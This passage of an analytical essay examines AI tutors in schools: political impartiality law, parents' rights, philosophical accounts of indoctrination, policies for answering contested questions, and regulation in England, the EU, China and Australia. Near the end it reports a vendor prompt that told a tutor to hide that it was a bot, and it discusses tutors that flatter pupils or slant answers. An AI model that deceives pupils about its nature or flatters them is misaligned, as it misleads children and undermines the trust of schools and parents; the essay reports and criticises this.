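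Democracies promote official values too, as England's list shows. When West Virginia introduced the compulsory flag salute, its law already required schools to teach "the ideals, principles and spirit of Americanism", and the Supreme Court did not overturn that teaching requirement. A company selling one tutor in London, Shanghai and Dallas would have to adapt it to the different values that schools are expected to promote in each city.

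### Who is speaking

A school chooses an AI tutor, a vendor writes its prompt and another company trains the model, so any of them may contribute to a slanted answer. In England the legal duty falls on the school. Sections 406 and 407 bind local authorities, governing bodies and heads, and do not mention suppliers.

The guidance covers outside organisations that schools invite in, though it doesn't mention AI. The duties don't apply to these organisations directly, but the Department for Education says that "schools remain responsible for what is said to their pupils". The school should agree the content beforehand and preferably keep a teacher in the room. If a speaker is one-sided, the school can correct that in a follow-up lesson. An AI tutor is rather like a visiting speaker who talks to every pupil separately and in private, so the school is just as responsible but knows far less about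 what needs correcting.

Section 407 also leaves gaps because it covers pupils only while they are "in attendance" at school or taking part in its extra-curricular activities. It is unclear whether this includes a pupil who uses the school's tutor for homework in the evening. It almost certainly excludes a pupil who chooses to use ChatGPT at home, which is how many pupils first encounter AI.

The European Court of Human Rights has held that a state can't delegate its duty to secure the right to education to private bodies. That principle concerns access to schooling, and the Court would have to extend it to cover respect for parents' convictions. If it did, Estonia could not answer a parent's complaint about ChatGPT Edu by saying that OpenAI is responsible.

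In the United States, the Constitution restrains public bodies, so it binds a public school that assigns an AI tutor but generally not the tutor's vendor. State law can cover vendors too. Florida's ban, for example, applies to instruction by "school personnel or third parties", which seems to include vendors.

Official guidance on AI in schools has not settled any of these questions. The Department for Education's *Generative AI product safety standards* list laws and guidance relevant to the filtering standard, including the Online Safety Act and the duty to promote equality, but not sections 406 and 407. The department says suppliers are responsible for standards that another company further up the supply chain has to meet, so schools can at least ask their supplier about the model. The department's *Module 3 transcript*, part of its staff training materials, lists biased content as a risk.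 The Council of Europe's *Relevant human rights and principles*, from its handbook on AI, summarises the right to education at some length without mentioning parents' convictions.

These laws place the duty on the school, which knows the least about the model. They place no duty to pupils on the company that trained the model, even though it knows the most. A school can try to fix this by contract, for example by requiring the vendor to test for slant and report changes, but the school would still have to answer to parents.

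### Balance in a conversation or over a course

Under the guidance, English schools should give pupils a range of views over time, but they don't have to achieve balance in every lesson. Teachers can spend several lessons on socialism alone if they present it without bias and make clear that people dispute it.

This works because a teacher plans the course and knows what the class heard last week. An AI tutor may have no record of last week, and each pupil asks it different questions. If it chose at random between the fairness reply and the readiness reply, the two would be about even across a large school, but some pupils would still get a one-sided picture. A pupil who asked once would get only one of the replies, and one in eight of those who asked four times would get the same reply every time.

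Requiring balance in every message would be too strict. Tutors keep their messages short, and a pupil who asks for the best argument against votes at 16 should get it. Under the guidance, teachers should not apply balance mechanically. It might be sensible to judge balance across one pupil's work on one topic, so that by the time she hands in her essay she has met the main opposing views through the tutor, her teacher or a book.

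The law may require more of an AI tutor than of a teacher. Whether a step is "reasonably practicable" depends on how hard it is. No head can listen to every lesson, and the department says that nobody has to. But a vendor can instruct a tutor in one line to raise both fairness and readiness before asking which matters more, and can check afterwards whether it did. A school that never asked for this would struggle to argue that it was impracticable.

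### How parents can object to text that doesn't exist yet

A parent who finds a page of a history textbook unfair can show it to the head, who can decide what to do before the class reaches it, but an AI tutor has no such page to show. *Parental Rights in the Age of AI Education*, an article in *The American Mind*, makes this comparison and argues that judging what a model might tell a child can take expertise that most families lack. The article, published by the conservative Claremont Institute, is openly partisan and expects the slant to come from the left, but parents of any politics would have the same difficulty.

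The order in *Mahmoud* relied on the material being fixed. A school can tell parents that it will read *Uncle Bobby's Wedding* on Thursday, but it can't warn them that a pupil will ask her AI reading tutor that day why the two princes in a story got married. Even with books, the three dissenting judges thought it would be impossible to administer notice and opt-outs for every lesson that might touch on religion, Religion News Service reported. The Education Law Association (2026) has since suggested that the decision may not change schools' practice so drastically, though its effect is still unclear.

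Letting parents block particular topics is one possible solution, but their choices would reveal a good deal about the family's religion to the school, and perhaps to the vendor. The European Court of Human Rights considered a similar problem in *Folgerø and Others v. Norway* (2007), in which humanist parents objected to a compulsory subject that gave Christianity more weight than other religions and philosophies. Norway offered to excuse their children from some activities, but not from learning the content. The Court found this inadequate, partly because the distinction was hard to apply in practice, and partly because asking for exemptions risked exposing the family's private life and could deter parents. In a later Turkish case, it disapproved of making parents tell the school what they believed.

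Parents could instead withdraw their child from the tutor altogether. This reveals less and is simple to run, but the child would lose help with fractions because of something the tutor might say about marriage. The Court in *Mahmoud* held that a state can't make free public education conditional on accepting a religious burden. If a tutor became the main way a school taught mathematics, parents could argue that withdrawal was no real choice.

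A school can review an AI tutor's conversations more easily than a teacher's, because the software can keep a record. The judges in *Mahmoud* thought it unrealistic to make parents rely on young children's memories of a lesson, and a transcript is far better. It comes too late for a parent who wanted to prevent the conversation, but it suits the English approach, which mostly corrects mistakes after they happen. The Department for Education gives the example of a teacher who tells a class that one country's political system is objectively the best in the world. After a complaint, the school might ask the teacher to explain in the next lesson that this was a personal view. If an AI tutor had made the claim, the school could search the records and find every pupil who had received the same answer.

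Someone has to complain first, though, and one child's transcripts may contain nothing that looks wrong. The Society of Conservative Lawyers has published a proposal to give English parents access to teaching materials and a right to sue schools over political indoctrination. For an AI tutor, "materials" would have to include the system prompt and the results of tests on many conversations, or parents would gain very little.

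Some vendors avoid the problem by making the tutor more like a textbook. Third Space Learning's *DfE Generative AI Product Safety Standards* describes the company's spoken mathematics tutor, Skye, as a "closed-loop" product that takes pupils through pre-approved lessons and doesn't generate free-form content. A school can inspect such lessons in advance, and parents could too. But this approach suits mathematics, where lessons follow a planned route and pupils make many of the same mistakes. A pupil studying the Russian Revolution may ask about anything from bread prices to whether killing the Tsar's children was justified, and a tutor limited to approved lessons would often have no answer.

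## Indoctrination, neutrality and what a tutor should say on contested questions

Laws limit what a school may promote, but they don't define when it is wrong to influence a child's values. Philosophers of education have debated that question for decades, mostly with human teachers in mind. An AI tutor could indoctrinate a pupil without anyone intending it to, under the account of indoctrination that best fits software. The slants researchers have measured so far are more likely to cause the lesser fault of teaching an open question as if it were settled.

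### Whether software can indoctrinate

Philosophers have defined indoctrination by the teacher's intention, the content, the method or the outcome, and these definitions lead to different verdicts on the following case. Suppose an AI tutor convinced a pupil that eating meat is wrong, and she now thinks anyone who questions this is a bad person. Nobody at the school, the vendor or the model company wanted this. The tutor always gave reasons and never wrote anything false, but it praised her more warmly when she agreed and described meat-eaters as people who hadn't thought about the matter yet.

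Ivan Snook, a New Zealand philosopher, defended the intention account in *Indoctrination and Education* (1972). For him, a teacher indoctrinates by teaching a claim with the intention that pupils believe it regardless of the evidence. Neither the tutor nor anyone behind it had that intention, so by his definition nobody indoctrinated the pupil. The account explains why a ministry that orders a one-sided system prompt seems worse than a vendor that overlooks a slant. But it excuses carelessness. Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, argues that a teacher can do wrong by promoting a view without intending to. If "intention" also covered foreseen results, a vendor that found the slant in its own tests and released the tutor anyway would count as indoctrinating.

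On the content account, indoctrination means teaching doctrines, usually political or religious ones, which explains why nobody calls teaching Pythagoras' theorem indoctrination. Beddor (2023) objects with an imaginary re-education camp where inmates recite Darwin every morning and scrub latrines if they express doubts. They leave as fervent believers in evolution, and the camp has clearly indoctrinated them, though evolution is neither a political nor a religious doctrine. A narrower version of the account covers only false or unjustified ideologies, but 1000-Word Philosophy's *Indoctrination* (2022) objects that reasonable people disagree about which ones those are. The account also makes whether the tutor has indoctrinated its pupil depend on whether vegetarianism is an ideology, when the problem seems to be how the pupil holds her belief.

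On the method account, teaching is indoctrination when it bypasses a pupil's reason, for example by punishing questions. The tutor gave reasons, but it also warmly praised the pupil for agreeing, which is not a reason, so on this account it partly indoctrinated. Applied strictly, the account would condemn most of what happens in a primary school. A six-year-old who learns that everyone is welcome in the classroom has not assessed the arguments for it. *The Limits of Indoctrination Talk* (Blog of the APA, 2026) points out that the ability to weigh reasons is what teaching develops.

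The outcome account defines indoctrination by the state of mind it produces in the pupil. Siegel (2009), in *Open-mindedness, Critical Thinking, and Indoctrination*, discusses a version by Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena, for whom indoctrination is teaching that produces closed-minded belief. A closed-minded believer is "unable or unwilling to give due regard to reasons" for contrary beliefs because she is too emotionally attached to her own. The belief has become part of who she is, so evidence against it feels like a threat. This describes the pupil, and the account applies to her even though her teacher was a program.

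Siegel also judges by outcome, but he thinks the basic fault is a "non-evidential style of belief", meaning that the pupil doesn't base her beliefs on evidence. Closed-mindedness is one way this can show. The difference matters when a pupil thinks eating meat is wrong only because the tutor told him so, has never checked, and would drop the belief if the tutor changed its answer. Callan and Arena would call this credulity or intellectual laziness rather than indoctrination, but on Siegel's account it could be indoctrination.

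AI tutors seem more likely to make students credulous than closed-minded. In the experiments on moral advice, adults found an AI's advice no less persuasive when it came without reasons. If Siegel is right, much ordinary reliance on a tutor might count as mild indoctrination. That stretches the word, but schools should still care about students' credulity.

Siegel and his opponents agree that people can be indoctrinated to different degrees and can recover. Tillson sees another problem with judging teachers by outcomes alone, since whether a teacher acted well would then depend on luck. He would also count the outcomes that a teacher *risks*. A vendor that releases a history tutor without checking it for slant puts every pupil at risk, including those who come to no harm.

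Taylor (2017), in *Indoctrination and Social Context*, objects that outcome accounts usually picture one indoctrinator and one victim. She proposes looking at the whole system of people with authority who help produce or reinforce closed-mindedness. This approach suits AI tutors well, since a rater who prefers warm replies, a vendor who asks for encouragement and a teacher who never reads the chats may together close a pupil's mind even if each acts innocently.

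None of the experiments on chatbots and opinions set out to measure closed-mindedness. A reader whose opinion moves 0.10 points after a history summary may be just as willing to listen to objections as before. The sycophancy experiments came closer, since they found that a chatbot's agreement made people more certain they were right. Researchers could test for indoctrination more directly by asking pupils, at the start and end of a year with an AI tutor, to give the best argument against their own opinion.

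### Tests of a contested question

A school needs to know which questions its AI tutor may answer outright. Michael Hand, a philosopher at the University of Birmingham, defines directive teaching as teaching a claim with the intention of persuading pupils that it is true or false. Tillson's emphasis on visible behaviour is more useful here, because an AI tutor has no intentions. The behaviour he points to occurs in nearly every message an AI tutor sends. It includes marking an answer as correct, asserting a claim, and what he calls "micro-directivity", such as saying "that's right" to one pupil or challenging one comment and letting another pass.

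The simplest test of whether a question is contested is whether a fair number of people disagree about it. The British philosopher Robert Dearden called such questions behaviourally controversial, but he thought disagreement alone was too weak a test and preferred what Hand calls the epistemic criterion. Under this criterion, a question is open only if people can hold opposing views on it without going against reason, and teachers should teach the answer as true if the evidence settles it.

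Other philosophers ask which questions the public values of a liberal state leave unsettled. Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding the Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, discusses Matthew Clayton and David Stevens's version of this approach. They say that a state school may not take sides between citizens who disagree but accept one another as free and equal and want to cooperate fairly.

The table applies the tests to five cases. The entries are interpretations, and defenders of each test would dispute some of them.

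| Case | Do people disagree? | Does the evidence leave it open? | Do public values leave it open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Yes, in many places | No | Arguably yes |
| Whether slavery was wrong | Hardly anyone today, but many in 1850 | No, if argument can settle moral questions | No |
| Abortion | Yes | Probably | Mostly |
| Climate policy | Yes, and about the science too | Yes, but not the human cause of warming | Yes, within limits of fairness |
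| The killing of protesters in Beijing in June 1989 | Depends on the country | Not whether it happened | They give no reason to hide it |

Slavery is the worst case for the disagreement test. Under that test, a teacher in South Carolina in 1850 would have had to present slavery as an open question, or perhaps as plainly right, since few people there dared to say otherwise. The public-values test most clearly supports teaching that slavery is wrong, because nobody can regard people as free and equal and also own them. The epistemic criterion supports the same conclusion only if some moral claims can be justified, as Hand believes they can.

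Evolution is a hard case for the public-values test because a citizen can respect everyone's freedom and still reject evolution on religious grounds. Clayton and Stevens accept that most scientific findings can't win the agreement of everyone they count as reasonable, but they allow the state to teach contested facts that citizens need to fulfil their duties. Tillson thinks this exception defeats the rule, because a government can't judge whether a false belief will stop people fulfilling their duties without taking a side on whether the belief is false.

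Adam Laats and Siegel suggest, as a compromise, that science lessons aim for pupils to understand evolution without aiming for them to believe it. An AI tutor could easily do this by writing "the theory says" instead of "this happened". Tillson replies that it makes little sense to teach pupils to believe whatever the evidence supports, show them that the evidence supports evolution, and then claim not to be encouraging them to believe it. He accepts the compromise as a tactic where parents might otherwise take their children out of the school.

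The tests mostly agree that abortion is an open question, though a philosopher who found one side's arguments decisive could use the epistemic criterion to justify teaching that side. On climate, how much today's taxpayers should give up for people born in 2100 is open on every test, but whether humans are warming the planet is open only on the disagreement test. EdCan, a Canadian education network, warns that presenting such settled matters as open may suggest to pupils that facts are negotiable.

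A government can control what people are able to disagree about, as China's has with the Beijing killings. Its censors have kept the subject out of schools and off the internet, so many pupils there have never heard of it and there is little public dispute to observe. A tutor following the disagreement test would give one answer in Shanghai and another in Taipei, even though the evidence is the same in both cities. Tillson says that even in North Korea, state decisions about schooling fail to the extent that they fall short of his principles, but a company that wants to sell tutors in such countries may find that hard to act on.

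In *The Political Classroom*, Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy, American researchers who studied political discussion in high schools, proposed a more practical version of the disagreement test. They count a question as open if it has real traction in politics, for example on ballots, in courts or in party platforms. By this test, an eccentric who denies the Holocaust doesn't make it an open question. Using this test also prepares pupils for the arguments they will meet as voters. Hess and McAvoy worry that Hand's test would have a teacher present one answer on same-sex marriage as right while the state was about to vote on it. Tillson replies that a teacher who wants pupils to reach a true belief doesn't have to announce it, and can still hold a discussion in which they disagree fiercely.

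Hand gave two arguments for his test, and Tillson accepts neither. The first is that if a teacher won't endorse a well-supported claim, pupils will conclude that consensus matters more than evidence. But as Warnick and Smith replied, pupils may think the teacher wants them to work it out for themselves. The second is that a teacher can persuade pupils of an unproven claim only by non-rational means. Tillson points out that evidence can be good enough to make a belief reasonable without making the opposite belief unreasonable.

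Tillson applies the test only to what he calls momentous claims, where being wrong has serious consequences. If only doctors knew that smoking causes cancer, and a dying smoker asked his doctor why nobody had told him, "you never asked" would be a terrible answer. This is awkward for AI tutors, which mostly wait for questions. In *Revisited* (2025), Hand still defends the epistemic criterion, particularly against what he calls the "value worry".

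For an AI tutor, the disagreement test looks the weakest, because a model's vast training text includes disputes about almost everything. The epistemic criterion works well for facts, where a vendor can defer to experts. It is harder to use on moral questions, because people don't agree on who the experts are, so the public-values test gives firmer guidance on those. Under Tillson's version of the epistemic criterion, teachers should encourage confidence in proportion to the evidence. This lets a tutor tell a pupil that a claim is likely but unproven, without having to choose between "settled" and "open".

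### The argument that no tutor can be neutral

Some critics think that the search for a test is pointless because every tutor takes sides anyway. The argument runs as follows.

1. Teaching requires choices about what to include, what to put first and how to word it.
2. Each of these choices favours some values over others.
3. A neutral tutor would not favour any values.
4. So no tutor can be neutral.
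5. Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible.
6. So the demand for neutral tutors is empty.

The first premise is clearly true, as the two replies about the voting age illustrated. The second holds for the lessons that matter here, though arguably not for choices such as using 48 instead of 56 in a multiplication exercise, which favours nobody. Even silence reflects a choice about values. The Blog of the APA, for example, calls leaving classroom walls bare "an equally value-laden decision".

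The argument goes wrong at premise 3. Hardly anyone who asks for neutral schools wants them to have no values. England requires its schools to promote democracy, and Stenhouse's "neutral chairman", described below, insisted on courtesy and evidence. People usually want schools to be fair to the different sides of a particular dispute, and fairness comes in degrees. No referee can be perfectly impartial, but we can still tell a decent one from a corrupt one.

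A school can also check a tutor's fairness with paired prompts or a survey like Stray's. If one tutor fails such a test more often than another, a school that requires fairness knows which to buy. In *Does Indoctrination Still Matter?* (2025), Hand likewise rejects the claim that indoctrination is unavoidable.

The critics are right, though, that every fairness check requires someone to decide which sides to compare. A tutor might treat Democrats and Republicans equally and never mention that a pacifist or a monarchist would reject both. Treating two parties fairly is worthwhile, but a vendor shouldn't advertise it as neutrality.

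### An open future and the values worth teaching

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future. They can't yet make many of the choices adults can, such as what to believe or how to live, so others must keep those choices available until they can. One of his examples was the Amish, a US Christian group that lives mostly without modern technology. In 1972 the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after eighth grade, which left the children poorly prepared for any life except an Amish one.

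A tutor that made one way of life seem the only sensible one would narrow a child's future in a similar way, though to a much smaller degree. The argument gives a school a reason to object even if the tutor's values are good. It also counts against a tutor that always agrees with the child's family, since school may be the only place where she hears other views.

But no upbringing can keep every option open. A child raised with a phone and a secular school can join the Amish at 18 but can't have had an Amish childhood. Ebels-Duggan, in *Featured Philosop-her*, goes further, arguing that Feinberg's ideal is confused both as a guide for parents and as grounds for the state to intervene. The right is more plausible as a ban on closing off a child's main choices than as a duty to maximise them. Tillson adds that free choice requires the truth. Someone who devotes his life to a purpose based on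 a mistake would probably have wanted to know that it was.

An open future is compatible with teaching some values as correct. *Should Teachers Share Their Political Views in the Classroom?* (McAvoy, 2017) describes the political theorist Amy Gutmann's view that a democracy may use its schools to preserve itself. In her view, schools may teach honesty, religious toleration and mutual respect because citizens need these to reason together, and they may teach against racism. They may not use education to restrict "rational deliberation" between rival ideas of a good life and a good society. Gutmann calls this limit nonrepression, and it applies to majorities and governments as much as to anyone else.

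Hand makes the case starting from the aim of moral education, which is for children to follow moral standards and believe they are justified. As Ferkany explains in *Review of A Theory of Moral Education*, this aim creates a dilemma because reasonable people disagree about morality, and teaching a disputed standard as correct looks like indoctrination. Hand answers that everyone can see the justification for some standards. People have limited sympathy for one another and have to share scarce goods, so without rules against killing, stealing and cheating they would be in constant conflict. Schools can teach those rules as correct and leave questions such as eating meat open.

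*Moving beyond rationalistic responses to the concern about indoctrination in moral education* argues that this justification fails by its own standards and might lead a teacher to indoctrinate pupils by accident. Even if the justification works, it covers only a short list of rules, though that may be enough for a tutor. If a pupil asks whether it is all right to copy her friend's coursework, the tutor should clearly say no and explain why.

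Teachers' practice does not fit either theory neatly. McAvoy reports that many of the teachers she and Hess studied told their students that voting is a duty, although American adults are free not to vote.

### Five ways to answer

Suppose a 14-year-old asks her tutor whether it is wrong to eat meat. The replies below are invented.

| Policy | Possible reply | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | "I don't give opinions on that." | Suggests that the topic is off limits |
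| Balance | "Some people think so because animals suffer. Others think it's fine if the animals live well." | The tutor picks the sides |
| Question | "What would make it wrong, in your view?" | She has nothing to go on |
| State a view | "I think factory farming is hard to defend, and here is why." | One opinion reaches every pupil |
| Refer | "This would be a good one to discuss with your teacher or at home." | She may get only one side there, or no answer |

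The best-known attempt to teach by questioning was the Humanities Curriculum Project, which the British education researcher Lawrence Stenhouse started in 1967 for pupils aged 14 to 16. Pupils used collections of articles, literature and film to discuss subjects such as war, poverty and relations between the sexes, and the teacher acted as a "neutral chairman". According to *Changing the World of the Classroom by Understanding It* (Rudduck, 1988), Stenhouse wanted teachers to stay out of the argument because their traditional authority might give their views undue weight.

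*Safari Profiles* (MacDonald, 1975) lists the chairman's tasks as listening, summarising, bringing in new evidence, tolerating silence and stopping the group from agreeing too soon. Pupils didn't have to understand the material beforehand, because they were supposed to come to understand it through discussion. Most teachers found the role hard. In his evaluation, MacDonald concluded that schools were far more authoritarian than they realised, and that results ranged from dismal failure to spectacular success. The tests of pupils had serious flaws, but suggested that pupils' language skills and self-esteem improved if their teachers had training.

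A language model could follow most of the chairman's instructions without getting tired or letting an opinion slip as a teacher might. But Stenhouse's method depended on a group of pupils whose disagreements the chairman protected, and a pupil alone with a tutor has no group. If the tutor only asks questions, she hears no view except her own. To expose her to other views, the tutor would have to supply the arguments classmates would have made, and it would then be choosing which arguments she hears, as it would under a policy of balance.

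Critics on the right thought the project's materials on race were inflammatory, and critics on the left wanted teachers to condemn racism openly. So researchers compared neutral and didactic teaching. Bagley (1982), in *Teaching About Race Relations*, describes a study of about 2,000 pupils aged 15 and 16 in 39 English schools. For three months, about 500 pupils had a teacher who acted as a neutral chairman, another 500 had one who taught the same materials didactically, 500 did role-play, and the rest served as a comparison group.

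Six months after the lessons ended, pupils with either kind of chairman had become more tolerant than the comparison group. The role-play group showed a similar but not statistically significant change. At 18 months the effects were smaller but still significant, and the didactic approach had the clearest lasting effect. Some pupils in every programme became less tolerant, especially those who felt alienated from school and came from poor areas.

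Bagley's short report doesn't give the sizes of these changes, and the researchers retested only the pupils they could still reach. The study is still unusually relevant because it followed schoolchildren for much longer than any of the chatbot experiments followed adults. If tolerance is a value that schools should teach, the study supports teaching it openly. It also implies that a teacher who takes a stand can change pupils' attitudes for more than a year, which is a reason for caution on questions where schools shouldn't take sides. Lessons in which the teacher stayed neutral about opinions also affected pupils' attitudes.

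Hess and McAvoy give the best evidence on teachers who state their views. In their survey of American high-school students, 79% of 518 thought it was fine for social studies teachers to share opinions. The researchers found no sign that classes moved towards their teachers' politics, and about 77% of students did not expect to adopt their teacher's view. The 23% who did, equivalent to about six pupils in a class of 25, tended to be poorer and to know less about politics.

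These are students' predictions about themselves, and people may not notice when they have been influenced. Students in classes where the teacher kept quiet also said they had to "think more". But in a follow-up survey, 297 students agreed with their own teacher's policy, whatever it was, and only 12 disagreed, so a school can't learn much about which policy is better by asking whether pupils like it.

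A teacher's opinion is also one among many, but an AI tutor's may not be. McAvoy discusses a teacher who wears a Hillary Clinton badge to school during the 2016 election. If colleagues wear different badges, pupils see one adult taking part in politics, but if every teacher wears the same badge, the school appears to have taken a side. A single AI tutor that gave its opinion in every subject would be close to the second situation.

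Some of the benefits of disclosure are also lost when the tutor is software. Teachers who share their views hope to show pupils how a person reasons from evidence and experience to a conclusion. An AI tutor can give reasons, but it has no vote and no personal experience of the issue, so "I think" gives a false impression of what its answer is based on. It would be more honest to attribute the opinion to people who hold it.

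Thomas Kelly argued for "committed impartiality", in which teachers ensure a fair hearing for all sides and also say what they think. That may well be right for a teacher whom pupils know, but an AI tutor should probably ensure the fair hearing without offering a view of its own.

Telling an AI tutor not to give opinions is not enough to keep them out of its answers. McAvoy uses the term "political seepage" for views that slip out as asides, as when an economics teacher says that all the indicators improved under President Obama and that anyone who disagrees is ignorant. Other researchers found that teachers rarely remember such slips and believe they keep their views to themselves. A system prompt that bans opinions would not reliably stop a model from describing opponents of a policy as people who "still worry", and it would make the slant harder to spot because the tutor would appear neutral.

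McAvoy's example of a gun control discussion suggests a better combination. Students have spent two weeks on the subject and ask their teacher what he thinks. He opposes a ban on assault rifles, but he tells them to decide for themselves and asks someone from each side to give the best argument for the other side. A tutor could do the same once a pupil has read something about both sides. For the question about meat, it might set out the main arguments in two or three sentences, ask the pupil which she finds strongest, and then give the best objection to it.

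That policy should be the default for contested questions put to older pupils, though nobody appears to have tested it against the others in an AI tutor. Unlike sycophancy, it treats pupils on both sides alike. The other policies have narrower uses. The tutor should state the answer when a question is settled, such as whether the Holocaust happened. Referring the pupil to someone else suits a seven-year-old who asks whether God is real, or a pupil whose question is really about her own family. Declining to answer is hard to justify except where a full answer would be dangerous, and even then the tutor should say why.

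### Who should choose the values

Someone has to decide which questions count as settled and what the default reply will be. Today companies make most of these decisions, because they train the models and a school that does nothing gets their defaults. This has practical advantages. Only the company can change the model, and a large company can afford to run thousands of tests and consult widely. It also wants customers of every political persuasion, so it has some reason to avoid offending them.

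Nobody elected the company that makes the tutor, and parents in Tallinn have no obvious way to influence a decision it makes in San Francisco. Pleasing customers also isn't the same as educating children, since a tutor that flatters pupils may sell better than one that gives them the best objection to their opinions.

The state has a better claim to authority. Voters can remove a government, and if schooling is compulsory, the public has some right to decide what schooling is for. Buss (2024) describes how American states took on a duty to provide free public education alongside the parents' duty to educate, and then made parents send their children to school. Gutmann's argument also favours the state, since a democracy has to produce citizens who can govern it.

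The case against the state is that governments, including elected ones, abuse this power. Bell, in *Liberating Youth from Propagation of Structural Injustice*, criticises American states that have banned teaching about antiracism and about gay and transgender identities, arguing that such bans deny children information that may be important to their wellbeing. Supporters of the bans would answer that elected legislators are entitled to stop schools from promoting contested ideas. Gutmann makes the same democratic argument for teaching toleration. A ban is easier to enforce through a national AI tutor than through textbooks, because a line in the tutor's prompt takes effect in every classroom at once, while a ban on textbook material depends on teachers to carry it out, and some will resist.

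Parents know their children and will live with the results. Letting them choose the tutor would also preserve variety, since children whose families chose different tutors would not all lean the same way. American courts have long protected this kind of variety. Buss notes that in the early twentieth century the Supreme Court recognised parents' right to educate children outside public schools and limited the state's control over what private schools taught.

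However, a tutor set to the parents' own views would be an odd way to school a child. It would repeat what she already hears at home, and it would never run out of patience or arguments. Feinberg's argument that children have a right to an open future counts heavily against this, and more heavily as the child gets older. Parents have a stronger claim to know what the tutor tells their child, and to object to it, than to decide its answers.

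Schools and teachers are best placed to judge a particular class. Hess and McAvoy treat a teacher's decision to disclose a view as a professional judgement that depends on pupils' ages and how politically mixed they are. An AI tutor has little information about whether the pupil asking about immigration is an immigrant herself. But teachers have their own leanings, and in Bagley's study those with negative attitudes to ethnic minorities tended to get worse results from the same materials. Most schools also lack the time and skill to test a model.

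Companies, governments, schools and parents should share the decision about what a tutor says on contested questions. Companies can be responsible for making the tutor follow its instructions and for publishing its defaults. An elected government can set a short list of values to teach as correct, if courts or an independent body can strike out items that suppress legitimate debate. Schools can choose how the tutor responds to everything else, and parents can see and challenge the school's policy. On eating meat, for example, the government would take no position, the school would have the tutor present both sides, and the pupil's parents could tell her what they think.

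## Oversight that governments, school systems and unions have proposed

Most rules for AI in schools are meant to protect pupils' privacy, safety and learning. A tutor could follow nearly all of them and still favor one side on contested questions, as long as it stayed polite and accurate. A few rules address political or moral content, but China's require an official view, Australia's are only guidance, and an American order on neutral AI covers federal agencies, not schools.

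A hypothetical AI tutor provides a useful test for each scheme. The tutor starts nearly every essay on the voting age with fairness and describes opponents of votes at 16 as people who "still worry". It does not flatter anyone, collect unnecessary data or make false statements.

### England's product safety standards

The Department for Education published standards for AI products in schools in January 2025. On 19 January 2026 it added sections on manipulation, mental health, and cognitive, emotional and social development. Chantler-Hicks reported in *AI used in schools should 'detect signs of learner distress'* that the standards are non-statutory. A supplier therefore doesn't break the law merely by ignoring them, but a school could make them binding on its supplier by writing them into the contract.

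Under the Department for Education's section on manipulation, products should not use "manipulative or persuasive strategies". Taken literally, that could cover both a slanted tutor and one that argues against a pupil's essay so that she can practise answering objections, which few teachers would want to lose. The department probably meant something narrower, because most of its examples concern tone or pressure, such as flattery, guilt and promises of reward.

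The ban on flattery should still protect pupils' values in two ways. It makes a tutor less likely to strengthen a pupil's existing opinions, and it limits the warm praise that could teach a class which arguments win approval. But the fairness tutor doesn't flatter anyone. Of the two invented replies about the voting age, only the other one might break the rule, because it opens with "Good topic!"

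A tutor that told a pupil outright that 16-year-olds deserve the vote would break the rule against "absolute, or unjustified confidence". This rule matters most for younger children, who wanted the chatbots they designed to sound sure. The fairness tutor follows the rule because it never gives a verdict.

The department also says products should not use statements such as "Your peers have already completed this task" to press pupils to conform. As written, the rule is about getting pupils to do their work. A supplier could sensibly extend it to loose remarks about what most people believe, since a generous robot raised children's estimates of how many other children share.

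The effect of the rule against "I think" is harder to predict. Under the rule, a tutor should avoid the phrase outside short, clearly marked role-play and use wording such as "this system generates suggestions from curriculum data". The education secretary, Bridget Phillipson, argued that when AI mimics people, children trust it too much and tell it too much. The rule should stop a tutor from presenting a slant as its own considered opinion. But it could also make the slant sound official, especially if the tutor attributes the model's choice to the curriculum. In Tomaino's experiments, people argued back less when they thought they were talking to an AI, so students may push back less against a tutor that sounds more like a machine.

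The rule against deceiving users is more straightforward. It would prohibit the instruction in the Eedi prompt not to let students know the model was a bot.

Suppliers should also keep a record of pupils' prompts and the product's responses. The product should alert staff when a pupil tries to reach harmful content, and report how long each pupil uses it and how often they ask it to do their thinking for them. Nobody has to check the responses for slant, but the logging clause is one of the most useful for detecting it because a school would need these records to look.

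The clause on expert oversight is the closest the standards come to addressing values. Suppliers should regularly consult educators, psychologists, child-safety experts and AI ethicists, and experts should monitor how the product affects pupils' development. Suppliers should also publish records of this oversight and a child-development impact plan with hypotheses, outcome measures and review dates. A supplier could include pupils' civic attitudes among those outcomes, but the standards contain no instruction to do so.

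Some clauses would weaken a tutor's influence whatever its slant. Under these clauses, products should have time limits by default and remind pupils that they can turn to other people, with messages such as "Consider asking a classmate or teacher about this". Suppliers should also test new versions before release and have a formal complaints process, but both cover safety, and a supplier may not regard a one-sided history lesson as a safety problem.

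None of the standards deals with political balance or moral content, so the fairness tutor would meet them all. The department could fix this by adding a line that asks suppliers to test for political balance, since schools already have a legal duty to provide it.

In *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, Davies suspected that many tools in schools would not yet meet the new standards, because the underlying models tend towards sycophancy and quick answers. His organisation had taken part in a consultation with students, who wanted proof that tools were safe, accurate and fair before schools used them, and expected the government to provide it.

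### Rules in other countries

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes four educational uses of AI as high-risk: deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and watching for cheating in tests. Evaluating outcomes includes using the results to steer a pupil's learning, so a tutor that marks answers and chooses the next exercise would probably count as high-risk, while one that only discusses essays might not.

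The EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to keep logs, allow for human oversight and check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination or harm fundamental rights. A tutor's bias towards one side of the debate over the voting age would be hard to classify as either. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so a school buying a tutor needs to check which date applies. The Act also bans manipulative techniques, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

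China checks the values in AI systems more thoroughly than the other governments discussed here. It requires public AI services to uphold official values, and a 2024 technical document explains how providers should test for this. Providers must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable. This testing could catch a slanted tutor, but only if the government disliked the slant. The education ministry's 2025 guidelines for schools bar primary pupils from using open-ended AI generation on their own, though teachers may use it with them in class.

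Australia's education ministers agreed on a framework for generative AI in schools in 2023. It calls for schools to use these tools in ways that expose people to diverse ideas and perspectives and avoid reinforcing biases. A teacher could cite this against the fairness tutor. But the framework is guidance, includes no test for compliance, and makes the school responsible rather than the company that made the tool.

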